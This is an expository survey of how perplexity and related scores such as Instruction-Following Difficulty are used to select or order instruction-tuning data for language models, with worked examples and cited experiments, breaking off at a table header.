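# Perplexity as a signal for selecting instruction-tuning data: high-perplexity, low-perplexity and curriculum approaches compared

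## What perplexity measures and how it is used to choose training data

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The lower the probability the model gave to the words that actually came next, the higher the perplexity. Engineers have long used it to compare language models, and researchers now also use it to choose examples for instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into a system that answers requests. Some researchers keep the examples that the model predicts badly, some keep those it predicts well, and some keep the middle of the range. Others keep all the examples and change only the order in which they are used for training.

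### Instruction tuning and the case for a subset

Developers pretrain a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, give an example from early work with GPT in which the model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, returned a similar request about the theory of gravity.

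Instruction tuning corrects this by continuing to train the model to predict the next token, now on pairs of instructions and good responses. In the procedure that Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, software wraps each pair in a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, cuts the text into tokens, and computes the training signal on the response tokens only. The model reads the instruction but is not penalised for failing to predict it.

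Instruction-tuning examples are plentiful. The Flan 2022 collection has 15 million from 1,836 tasks, and Alpaca, which is often used to test selection methods, has 52,002 generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. People train on subsets because training costs money, machine-written examples contain mistakes and mismatched answers, and large collections contain a lot of repetition. LIMA, a 2023 project, did the most to encourage the use of small subsets. Its model followed instructions well after fine-tuning on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*, take this as a sign that models acquire their knowledge of the world in pretraining and need only a little good instruction data afterwards. However, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data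 Selection*, report that many recent industrial models still use millions of examples, while most published selection methods draw on a single dataset of ten thousand to a few hundred thousand.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads from left to right and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Take a response of $N$ tokens and write $p_j$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that really appeared at position $j$. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

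$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln p_j$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the right-hand form as the textbook definition, the inverse of the text's probability with an $N$th root that removes the effect of length. Without the root, every long text would look improbable. Many papers rank examples by loss, which they call "negative log-likelihood", and others rank them by perplexity. The two rankings are identical because perplexity is the exponential of loss and the exponential function always increases, but averages and ratios of the two quantities differ.

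One can think of perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model reaches when it gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

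Suppose an instruction-tuning example pairs the instruction "Name the capital of France." with the response "It is Paris." The table gives invented probabilities for each response token, with and without the instruction as context.

| Token | Probability with the instruction | −ln p | Probability without it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
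| Paris | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.001 | 6.908 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| **Loss** (mean) | | 0.458 | | 2.761 |
| **Perplexity** | | 1.58 | | 15.8 |

The response has a conditional perplexity of 1.58 and a direct perplexity of 15.8. A researcher could also score the whole sequence, including the instruction. If the six instruction tokens had probabilities of 0.001, 0.1, 0.02, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5, the loss over all ten tokens would be 1.887 and the perplexity 6.6.

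One training example therefore has three different scores, which measure different things. Conditional perplexity matches training, where only the response tokens count. The instruction supplies 90% of the summed loss in the whole-sequence score, so ranking by that score would mostly sort examples by how unusual their instructions are. Direct perplexity reflects how unusual the answer is as a string, and the single token "Paris" supplies 63% of the summed loss here. Length also affects the score, despite the $N$th root. Adding four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each to the response would lower its direct perplexity from 15.8 to 4.2, even though "Paris" would be just as unexpected.

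Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Quantity to Quality* that a high conditional score need not indicate a hard instruction, since the answer itself may be hard to predict. They therefore divide the conditional score by the direct one to get the Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which is used in many experiments that keep hard examples.

When a response contains worked reasoning, researchers can also score only part of it. In *PPL-Factory*, Zhang and Gross (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 30% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and varied only which part of the text they scored. Accuracy was 38.97% when they scored the reasoning steps, 38.67% when they scored the final answer and 36.47% when they scored the full response, compared with 36.62% for a random 30%. With 10% of the data, scoring the reasoning steps matched random selection,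 and the other two methods did slightly worse. Seemingly minor choices, such as which text to score, can therefore change a result as much as the choice between hard and easy examples.

### Ranking examples with one model

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Researchers have traditionally used it to compare models on the same text. For example, on 1.5 million words of the Wall Street Journal, Jurafsky and Martin's simplest word-counting model scores 962, and a model that looks at the two preceding words scores 109. Data selection instead uses one scoring model to compare different texts.

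Absolute perplexity values are of little use outside the experiment that produced them. They are comparable between models only when the vocabularies are identical, and Taylor and McCoy note in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different ways of splitting text into tokens shift the values systematically. A rule such as "keep everything above 20" is therefore meaningless without the scoring model. Rankings are more consistent across models. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored three instruction datasets with several models and found very different scales but similar orderings. Between GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rank correlation of perplexities was 0.73 to 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. This agreement is good, but the models are far from interchangeable, and the top 5% of examples will differ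 noticeably between them.

The scoring model can also be fine-tuned on the target task before it scores any examples. Yin and Rush (2024) do this with a small validation set in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. Low perplexity then indicates that an example resembles the target task, which is different from being easy for the base model.

Once every example has a score, a selection method sorts the examples by score and picks from them by a rule until it reaches the selection budget, the number or share of examples it may keep. Most methods in the literature use one of four strategies.

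| Strategy | Examples used for training | A concrete rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the high end | Hard examples | The *K* highest scores ("Top-PPL" in Yin and Rush) |
| Keep the low end | Easy examples | The *K* lowest scores ("easy" in Zhang and Gross) |
| Keep the middle | Mid-range examples | The *K* scores nearest the median (Zhang and Gross), or a band from the 30th to the 60th percentile (Shu and colleagues) |
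| Keep all and order it | Every example | Train from low to high perplexity, or the reverse |

"Hard" and "easy" here refer to how well the scoring model predicts an example, not how difficult a person would find it. A mistyped answer is hard in this sense, and so is a correct answer in an unusual style. "Middle" can also mean different things. Besides the rule in the table, Zhang and Gross use one that samples at random between the 10th and 80th percentiles, a range that covers 70% of the data. Findings about the examples closest to the median may not hold for this wider band.

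### Three decisions that perplexity can inform

The four strategies concern which end of the perplexity scale to favour, but studies that seem to contradict each other often differ in what they use perplexity to choose between.

Perplexity is most commonly used to decide which instruction-response pairs to keep. Because the pairs contain different questions and answers, any cut on perplexity also changes the mix of topics, task types and answer lengths. If short factual answers score high and long essays score low, keeping the high-perplexity pairs produces a model trained on short factual answers. Perplexity may therefore not be the only cause of a difference in the model's performance. Some subsets also cover less of the full dataset's range, which is one reason random selection is hard to beat.

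Perplexity can also help decide which of several responses to keep for the same instruction. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, took questions from maths, coding and commonsense datasets and paired them with either the original human answers or answers written by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on each version, so the topics stayed the same while the responses differed in wording, detail and sometimes correctness. They use low perplexity under the target model, the one to be fine-tuned, as their measure of familiarity, meaning how close a response is to what that model would itself write. Preferring low-perplexity responses is compatible with preferring high-perplexity questions, because a hard question can have a familiarly worded answer.

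A curriculum keeps the whole dataset and changes only the order in which the model trains on the examples, usually from easy to hard. It can improve the final model or speed up learning, which saves compute only if training stops sooner.

The following sections group the evidence by how studies test these decisions. Some studies select pairs, some hold the questions fixed and change the answers, some correlate perplexity with results across many datasets and fine-tuned models, and some reorder the same data.

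### What scoring costs

Computing perplexity takes one forward pass, in which the scoring model runs over the text and produces the token probabilities. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and which Yin and Rush assume takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Scoring an example therefore takes about a third as much compute as training on it once. Methods that examine gradients, the adjustments themselves, take about as much compute per example as three forward passes. A score that combines conditional and direct perplexity needs two forward passes, one with the instruction and one without.

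Yin and Rush estimate that scoring their pool of about 96 million tokens with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes $1.53\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, about a third of the $4.5\times10^{18}$ needed for one training pass over the pool with the same model. Scoring everything and then training once on the best 10% therefore takes roughly 44% as much compute as training on the full pool. Without scoring, the same compute would be enough to train on a random 44% of the pool. Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity-based selection becomes the efficient choice when the model being trained is about five times larger than the scoring model.

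The compute used for scoring can be reduced. Superfiltering replaced Llama 2 with GPT-2 as the scoring model, which made filtering about 20 times faster. Training for several passes over the selected data also makes scoring a smaller share of the total compute, and a team can reuse the scores for later models. Still, when a paper reports "the same accuracy with 10% of the data", the saving in compute may be much smaller than the saving in data.

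### How studies judge the result

One of the two main ways studies compare fine-tuned models is benchmark accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. Common benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (maths problems). What the results show depends on whether the training pool resembles the benchmark. Zhang and Gross pick examples from GSM8K's training set and test on GSM8K, so they learn which maths problems best teach maths. Shu and colleagues pick from 2 million general examples and test on four different benchmarks, which is harder and closer to how developers build general assistants.

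Benchmarks say little about open-ended requests, and for these many studies use a win rate. Two models answer the same instructions and a stronger model acts as judge. In the procedure of *From Quantity to Quality*, GPT-4 or ChatGPT rates both answers from 1 to 10, then rates them again in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. A model wins if it comes out ahead in both orders, or ahead in one and level in the other. The winning score is then

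$$\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{all comparisons}}+1$$

so that 1 means parity with the reference model, which is normally one trained on the full dataset.

The two kinds of evidence can conflict for the same model, and so can measures of the same kind. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10% of the WizardLM dataset, choosing examples by how much each one helps the model with related examples. The judge preferred the result to the full-data model, with a winning score of 1.169. Accuracy rose from 61.32% to 64.90% on MMLU but fell from 55.42% to 52.84% on GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as judge, the win rate rose slightly from 6.02 to 6.11, but the win rate corrected for answer length fell from 14.75 to 13.13.

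Beating the full dataset is also weaker evidence for a selection rule than it appears, because a random subset sometimes beats it too. In Zhang and Gross's tests on MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 19.4% after training on the full dataset and 21.0% after training on a random 30% of it. Shu and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model on a random 3.5% of their 2 million examples, and it averaged 82.58, against 83.25 with all of them. A selection rule that reached 82.5 on that test would have kept nearly all of the full-data performance but done no better than random selection.

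To isolate the value of a score, a study needs to compare the model trained on the selected examples with a random baseline, a model trained on the same number of examples drawn at random. One draw may be lucky, so careful studies repeat it. Yin and Rush run five random seeds at their smallest budgets and three at the larger ones, and Shu and colleagues average five runs for every figure. Han and Huang's main comparisons are with the full dataset and four rival selection methods. Their winning scores show that 10% of the data can be enough, but not how much the choice of examples contributed.

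## Theoretical arguments for hard, easy and mid-range examples

Every part of the perplexity range has a plausible argument in its favour. Hard examples cause the largest updates to the model, easy examples do the least damage to its existing knowledge, and selecting from the middle of the range avoids both redundant and faulty data. These arguments lead to different predictions for different datasets. Much of the disagreement is about why an example has high perplexity.

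### Hard examples cause larger updates

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the correct token has logit $z_y$ and probability $p$, its loss is

$$-\ln p = -z_y + \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and the gradient of that loss with respect to the correct token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z_y} = p - 1$$

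Gradient descent raises the correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a correct token's logit is −0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and −0.99 if it gave it 0.01. Suppose one training step subtracts these gradients from the logits and the rest of the probability is spread thinly across many other tokens. The easy token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.909 and the hard one's from 0.01 to 0.026. The loss falls by about 0.01 on the easy token and 0.97 on the hard one, roughly a hundred times as much for the same computation. These figures are only illustrative, because real training adjusts shared parameters rather than logits.

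The standard loss makes its biggest corrections on facts and reasoning steps that the pretrained model rates as unlikely, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) see this as its strength in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*. By this argument, a model should learn the most from high-perplexity examples at a fixed selection budget.

However, perplexity is only loosely related to the size of the update. The loss on a token grows without limit as its probability falls, but the gradient on its logit never exceeds 1 in size. Lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the loss, from 4.6 to 9.2, but barely changes the gradient. Two ten-token responses can therefore have the same perplexity, about 2.8, but very different gradients. If nine tokens have probability 0.9 and one has 0.0001, the gradients on the correct tokens' logits add up to 1.9 in size, compared with 6.4 if all ten tokens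 have probability 0.36. A typo or a rare name can thus give a response a high perplexity ranking even if the response provides little training signal.

### Part of the loss is unlearnable

The main difficulty for the hard-example argument is that some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the standard decomposition. If the source of the text produces the next token $w$ with probability $P(w)$ and the model gives it $Q(w)$, then

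$$\underbrace{\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{1}{Q(w)}}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{1}{P(w)}}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

Perplexity measures entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence together. The entropy is the unpredictability of the source itself. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's, and it is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes is the loss of the best possible predictor.

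Two tokens that a model predicts with probability 0.25 both have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, but they can differ in how much the model has left to learn. If four continuations are equally likely and the model gives each a quarter, its prediction is already correct and it has nothing to learn. If only one answer is right and the model splits its probability evenly among four, it can still learn which one is right. Arora and Goyal give an example of the second case, a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two groups has a loss of 0.69, all of it divergence.

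The gradient is misleading in the same way. In the open four-way choice, the gradient is −0.75 for whichever token appears in the training text and +0.25 for each of the other three. Each token appears a quarter of the time, so over many examples these large updates cancel and the model learns nothing from them. A small selected subset may not contain enough examples for the updates to cancel, in which case the model learns the chance token choices in particular responses.

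Entropy can make up most of the loss. Arora and Goyal quote a formula, fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, that predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens it gives a loss of 1.86, of which 1.61, or 87%, is the constant term for entropy. These figures are for pretraining text, and many answers in instruction data are far more constrained. Still, they suggest that ranking by raw perplexity could largely sort texts by how unpredictable their sources are. The text alone also doesn't show how much of its loss is entropy, because someone has to judge what else could reasonably have come next.

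### Four causes of high perplexity

If a response token has a probability of 0.05 under the scoring model, its loss is about 3.0 and the gradient with respect to its logit is −0.95, regardless of why the probability is low. But whether the example is worth training on depends on the reason.

| Cause | Example | Worth training on? |
|---|---|---|
| Many valid answers | A story calls its lighthouse keeper "Tobias" | Yes, for variety, but the high score is no reason to prefer it |
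| Error or mismatched answer | A request for a translation gets a recipe | No |
| Unfamiliar style | An answer calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron" | Only if the developers want that style |
| Unknown fact | An answer gives the year a small museum opened | Yes, if the fact is correct and useful |

Stories are the clearest example of high-entropy text. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that the token in the training data is rarely the only valid continuation, and that training the model as though it were can make it overconfident.

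Errors do the most damage, and selecting for high loss finds them efficiently. Some researchers use high loss to detect bad data. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) describes the "small-loss trick", which at each pass over the data keeps, for example, the 75% of examples with the lowest loss and treats the rest as probably mislabelled. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested the opposite rule. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the tenth of each candidate batch with the highest loss. With clean labels, this reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for random choice. With 10% of the labels scrambled, it reached 28%, against 85% for random choice. If a tenth of the data is wrong and the rule keeps only a tenth, ranking by loss can select mostly mistakes.

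A model can learn a new style, but doing so can erode its general abilities. The icosahedron example comes from Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), who call such tokens "confident conflicts" in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. The model is nearly certain of "ball", so its prediction has low entropy and the target has a low probability. Anyone can compute this entropy, unlike that of the source. When they skipped the tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy, fine-tuning almost stopped eroding the model's general abilities. Their final method multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the prediction. After maths fine-tuning with this method, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 1.0 point on general tests, compared with 4.6 without it, and its maths score was practically the same.

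This separates some causes but confuses others. A model that confidently predicts a false answer also gives the true answer a low probability with low entropy, and training is meant to correct that error. Tokens where the model is uncertain keep their full weight, and these include the free choices a writer makes in telling a story.

The argument for hard examples is strongest for facts the model does not know, because the loss comes entirely from the divergence between the model's predictions and the true distribution, and the answer is worth learning. However, researchers dispute whether fine-tuning is a good way to teach new facts.

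### Reducible holdout loss

Mindermann and colleagues designed a score that tries to measure only the learnable part. The purpose of training is low loss on unseen data, so they set aside a holdout set and ask which candidate example would most reduce the loss on it. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. The amount by which an example improves prediction of the holdout set equals the amount by which the holdout set improves prediction of the example. For an input $x$ with answer $y$, the gain is

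$$L[y\mid x;\,D_t]\;-\;L[y\mid x;\,D_t, D_{ho}]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D_t$ is the data the model has already trained on and $D_{ho}$ is the holdout set.

Computing the second term would still require constant retraining, so they train one small model on the holdout set alone and use its loss instead, which they call the irreducible holdout loss. The reducible holdout loss is the current model's loss on the example minus this irreducible loss. These shortcuts are rough, and on a digit-recognition task the approximate score had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with a much more exact calculation.

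In an invented example, all four tokens start with a loss of 3.0. A model trained on the holdout set would still have a loss of about 2.9 on the storyteller's choice of name, which gives a score of 0.1. Its loss on the mismatched answer might rise to 3.6, for a score of −0.6. If the holdout set shares the unfamiliar style, the loss on that token might fall to 0.6, for a score of 2.4. The loss on the museum's opening year would stay at about 3.0, for a score of about zero, because nothing else in the data helps to predict it. Reducible holdout loss therefore favours examples whose lessons carry over to other examples. It discards errors, but also isolated facts, which a model can learn only by training on them.

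The method worked well in its original experiments. On Clothing-1M, a collection of a million web images with unreliable labels, it matched the accuracy of random selection in 18 times fewer training steps. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, a pretrained language model reached 80% accuracy with it and 76% with random selection. However, both are classification tasks with one label per example. The method also rescored candidates throughout training, so it stopped selecting an example once the model had learned it. Perplexity-based selection for instruction tuning usually scores all examples once, before training starts.

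*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) uses a simpler related measure for language models, "learnability", as a baseline. Learnability is the loss on an example before fine-tuning minus the loss afterwards. If the fine-tuning data included the scored examples, an example with a mistake that the model memorised can score as highly as one that taught it a new skill.

### Easy examples keep the model close to its starting point

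The argument for easy examples is that they limit catastrophic forgetting, the damage that fine-tuning does to a pretrained model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) argue in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* that a small fine-tuning set can distort the distribution learned from a vast amount of pretraining text if its examples lie far from what the pretrained model would write. They therefore choose, from several answers to the same instruction, the one to which the target model assigns the highest probability. Easy examples have small gradients, so they change the model less.

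The evidence that drift causes forgetting is mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) measures drift as the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the new task, and finds that it predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that drift explains 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets ($R^2$ of about 0.27), and more drift did not always mean more forgetting.

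Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, turned the idea into a rule that keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a weight

$$w = e^{-\ell/\tau}$$

where $\ell$ is the base model's loss on the example and $\tau$ is the median loss in the dataset. A perfectly predicted example has a weight of 1, an example at the median 0.37 and an example at three times the median 0.05. They fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on maths problems. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the weighting cost 0.8% accuracy on GSM8K and preserved 5.4% more accuracy on tests of the model's earlier abilities. Diao and colleagues tried the same weighting on three other models and saw smaller benefits. The loss of general ability shrank from 4.6 to 2.0 points, from 3.2 to 2.4 and from 6.0 to 5.2, while maths scores stayed within about a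 point of ordinary fine-tuning.

The objection to easy examples is that a model learns little from what it already predicts. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) notes that confidently predicted tokens quickly reach a loss near zero and then add less and less training signal. Sanyal and colleagues concede that too much weight on easy examples would probably hurt the new task, which is why their rule also keeps the weights spread out. Training on a dataset that the model already predicts perfectly would cause no forgetting, but also no learning.

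Easy examples should therefore work best when the model already has the ability and only needs to learn to use it on request, and worst when the task requires a new ability. A study that tests only the new task, such as one that trains and tests on maths problems, would also not detect their main benefit.

### Mid-range examples leave out the known and the noisy

The usual argument for mid-range examples combines the objections to hard and easy ones. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* explains that keeping examples around the median perplexity removes the easiest ones and the most perplexing ones, which may contain errors or be too difficult. Zhang and Gross add that mid-range examples are still learnable, and they base their selection objective on an example's benefit minus the harm from noise.

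Work on individual tokens makes this argument more exact. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), multiplies each target token's loss by $p$, the probability the model assigns to that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient with respect to the token's logit then has size $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$.

| Probability of the token | Loss | Standard gradient, 1 − p | Weighted gradient, p(1 − p) |
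|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The assumption about trust is the weak point. Xie and colleagues observe that a low probability can mean a doubtful label or a gap in the model's knowledge, and this weighting down-weights both equally. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports more stable training and better generalisation, but the method did badly in Diao and colleagues' tests. The three models averaged 63.5, 55.3 and 36.4 on maths with it, against 69.4, 66.5 and 40.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, and two of the three also lost more general ability.

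Selecting whole examples by perplexity can also hide local errors, because a response's perplexity is an average over its tokens. A response with nine tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.0001 has a perplexity of only about 2.8. A fluent, familiar answer with one wrong number would look much the same. Removing the highest-perplexity examples can therefore miss such answers, even though it removes those that are wrong throughout.

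If the argument holds, mid-range examples should work best in pools that contain both a lot of familiar material and a lot of faulty answers. In a carefully cleaned pool, hard examples should work at least as well as mid-range ones.

### Data quality and coverage

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, proved a result of this kind for a much simpler problem, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. An imperfect source labels the training points, and a separate judge decides which ones to keep. Hard points lie near the boundary between the classes and easy points far from it. When data are plentiful and the judge is nearly perfect, keeping the hard points gives the lowest test error if the source is also nearly perfect, and keeping the easy points gives the lowest test error if the source is poor. In their simulations, a small set of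 hard points beat the full dataset only when the data were plentiful and the source was strong.

They use the theorem to explain why a small curated dataset can give better overall results in maths training while more data helps on the hardest questions. On AIME, a competition exam, a model trained on 1,000 curated examples scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full set of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that the base model is a strong source for most questions and a weak one for the hardest. This fits the results, but they chose the labels "strong" and "weak" after seeing the results. Distance from a boundary is also different from perplexity, and a two-class problem has no equivalent of a story with many good endings. The theorem makes it plausible that the best direction changes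 with data quality, but it doesn't show where the change happens for a language model.

All of these arguments except Dohmatob and colleagues' consider examples one at a time, but a model may learn the same thing from two examples that are each worth learning. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) argue in *Rethinking Data Selection* that hard examples tend to occupy a narrow part of a dataset, so a random sample, which covers the dataset better, can match or beat them. Selecting any narrow band of perplexity could cause the same problem. If they are right, the problem should be worst at the smallest budgets, where a few near-identical kinds of example can fill the selection.

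## Experiments that keep the hard examples: Instruction-Following Difficulty

Training on hard examples requires a score that isn't also high for typos, odd strings and mismatched answers. *From Quantity to Quality* (Li et al., 2023) introduced an influential attempt at one, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). The method trains on the examples where the instruction helps the model least in predicting the response.

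### The method step by step

The experiments started from a base model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, and a dataset of instruction-response pairs. Li and colleagues then took five steps:

1. They ran each instruction through the base model and averaged the internal vectors of its tokens, which gave one vector per instruction.
2. They sorted these vectors into 100 clusters, drew 10 examples from each, and trained the base model on the resulting 1,000 examples for a single pass. They call the result the "pre-experienced" model.
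3. They used the pre-experienced model to compute two losses for every pair in the dataset, one with the instruction in front of the response and one with the response alone. The IFD is the conditional loss divided by the direct loss.
4. They discarded pairs with an IFD above 1. Context normally makes text easier to predict, so a response that is harder to predict after its instruction probably doesn't answer it.
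5. They sorted the remaining pairs and fine-tuned the base model for three passes on the top 5% or 10%.

The brief training in the second step gives the scoring model a basic ability to follow instructions, which makes its conditional loss more meaningful. About 300 examples were enough. With 100, the scores were barely better than the raw model's, and using more than 300 brought no further gain. When Li and colleagues instead scored the data with a model already trained on all of Alpaca, the selected subsets only matched full-data training, with winning scores of 0.968 to 1.005 (1 is parity), compared with 1.050 to 1.097 for the pre-experienced model's selections.

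Li and colleagues rejected plain conditional perplexity because of how models have changed. Older models learned both knowledge and the task during fine-tuning, so the loss on an answer was a fair measure of its difficulty. Large pretrained models already have most of the knowledge and mainly need to learn to follow instructions, so a high loss is a poor sign that the instruction itself is hard to follow.

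Five examples from their appendix show the difference. The first two numerical columns are their losses, and the last two are ratios calculated from those losses.

| Task | Direct loss | Conditional loss | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the coronavirus | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Write a poem about a struggle with an unseen force | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
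| Summarise a conversation about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Name the emotion in a frustrated tweet | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Quote a famous line from *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The coronavirus, car and tweet examples have similar conditional losses, between 0.60 and 0.70, so plain perplexity would treat them as about equally hard. Their ratios of losses are 0.91, 0.36 and 0.09. The model could write the coronavirus description almost as well without the request, whereas it could hardly have guessed the one-word answer "Frustration" without seeing the tweet. (The paper prints an IFD of 0.928 for the poem, but its own losses give 0.84.)

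### Dividing losses or dividing perplexities

The last column of the table is a different formula. In *Superfiltering* (2024), Li and colleagues kept the name IFD but divided the conditional perplexity by the direct perplexity. With conditional loss $c$ and direct loss $d$, the two versions are

$$\text{IFD}_{2023} = \frac{c}{d} \qquad\qquad \text{IFD}_{2024} = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{d}} = e^{\,c-d}$$

Both versions are above 1 exactly when $c$ is greater than $d$, so they discard the same pairs as mismatched. They can rank the remaining pairs in opposite orders. Suppose one response has a conditional loss of 1.0 and a direct loss of 1.5, and another has 2.0 and 2.8. The ratios of losses are 0.67 and 0.71, so the 2023 formula ranks the second response higher. The ratios of perplexities are 0.61 and 0.45, so the 2024 formula ranks the first higher.

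The 2023 formula divides the loss with the instruction by the loss without it. The 2024 formula divides the perplexities instead, so its result depends on how much loss the instruction removes. If the instruction reduces the loss from 1.0 to 0.5, the ratio of losses is 0.5. If it reduces the loss from 4.0 to 3.5, the ratio of losses is 0.875, but the ratio of perplexities is 0.61 in both cases. Dividing losses therefore favours inherently unpredictable text, such as poems.

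Dividing perplexities favours text that the model already predicts well. The conditional loss can't go below zero, so $e^{c-d}$ can't go below $e^{-d}$, which is one divided by the direct perplexity. The Jane Austen quotation has a direct loss of only 0.497, so its lowest possible score is 0.61. It scores 0.62, although the instruction removes nearly all of the loss. Li and colleagues chose this quotation in 2023 as an example their method should reject, and it ranks last of the five by the 2023 formula but second by the 2024 formula.

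The 2024 version has a simple interpretation. For a response of $N$ tokens, it equals

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{p(\text{response}\mid\text{instruction})}{p(\text{response})}\right)$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two pieces of text are associated. A high IFD therefore means that the instruction carries little information about the response *per token*. Long responses tend to score high because their later tokens are easy to predict from earlier ones, with or without the instruction, so response length may explain some of IFD's success.

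Later researchers have used both formulas, sometimes without noting the difference, so two teams that "select by IFD" may choose noticeably different examples from the same pool.

### The 2023 experiments

Li and colleagues tested the original method on Alpaca and on a cleaned version of WizardLM, which has about 64,000 examples made by having ChatGPT rewrite simple instructions into harder ones. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to about 1,000 test instructions. The Llama model trained on 5% of Alpaca beat the official Alpaca model, which was trained on all of it, and the model trained on 10% of WizardLM beat the one trained on the full dataset.

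People also preferred the models trained on selected data, though only slightly for WizardLM. Three evaluators compared answers to 100 instructions and decided by majority. The model trained on 5% of Alpaca won 49 comparisons, tied 25 and lost 26 against the model trained on the full dataset. The model trained on 10% of WizardLM won 37, tied 32 and lost 31 against its full-data counterpart.

Li and colleagues also trained on 5% subsets of Alpaca chosen in other ways. The table shows accuracy on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages four tests: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), MMLU and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The last column shows how often the evaluators preferred the high-IFD model to the model in that row.

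| Training data for Llama 7B | Average of four tests | MMLU | High-IFD model's wins / ties / losses |
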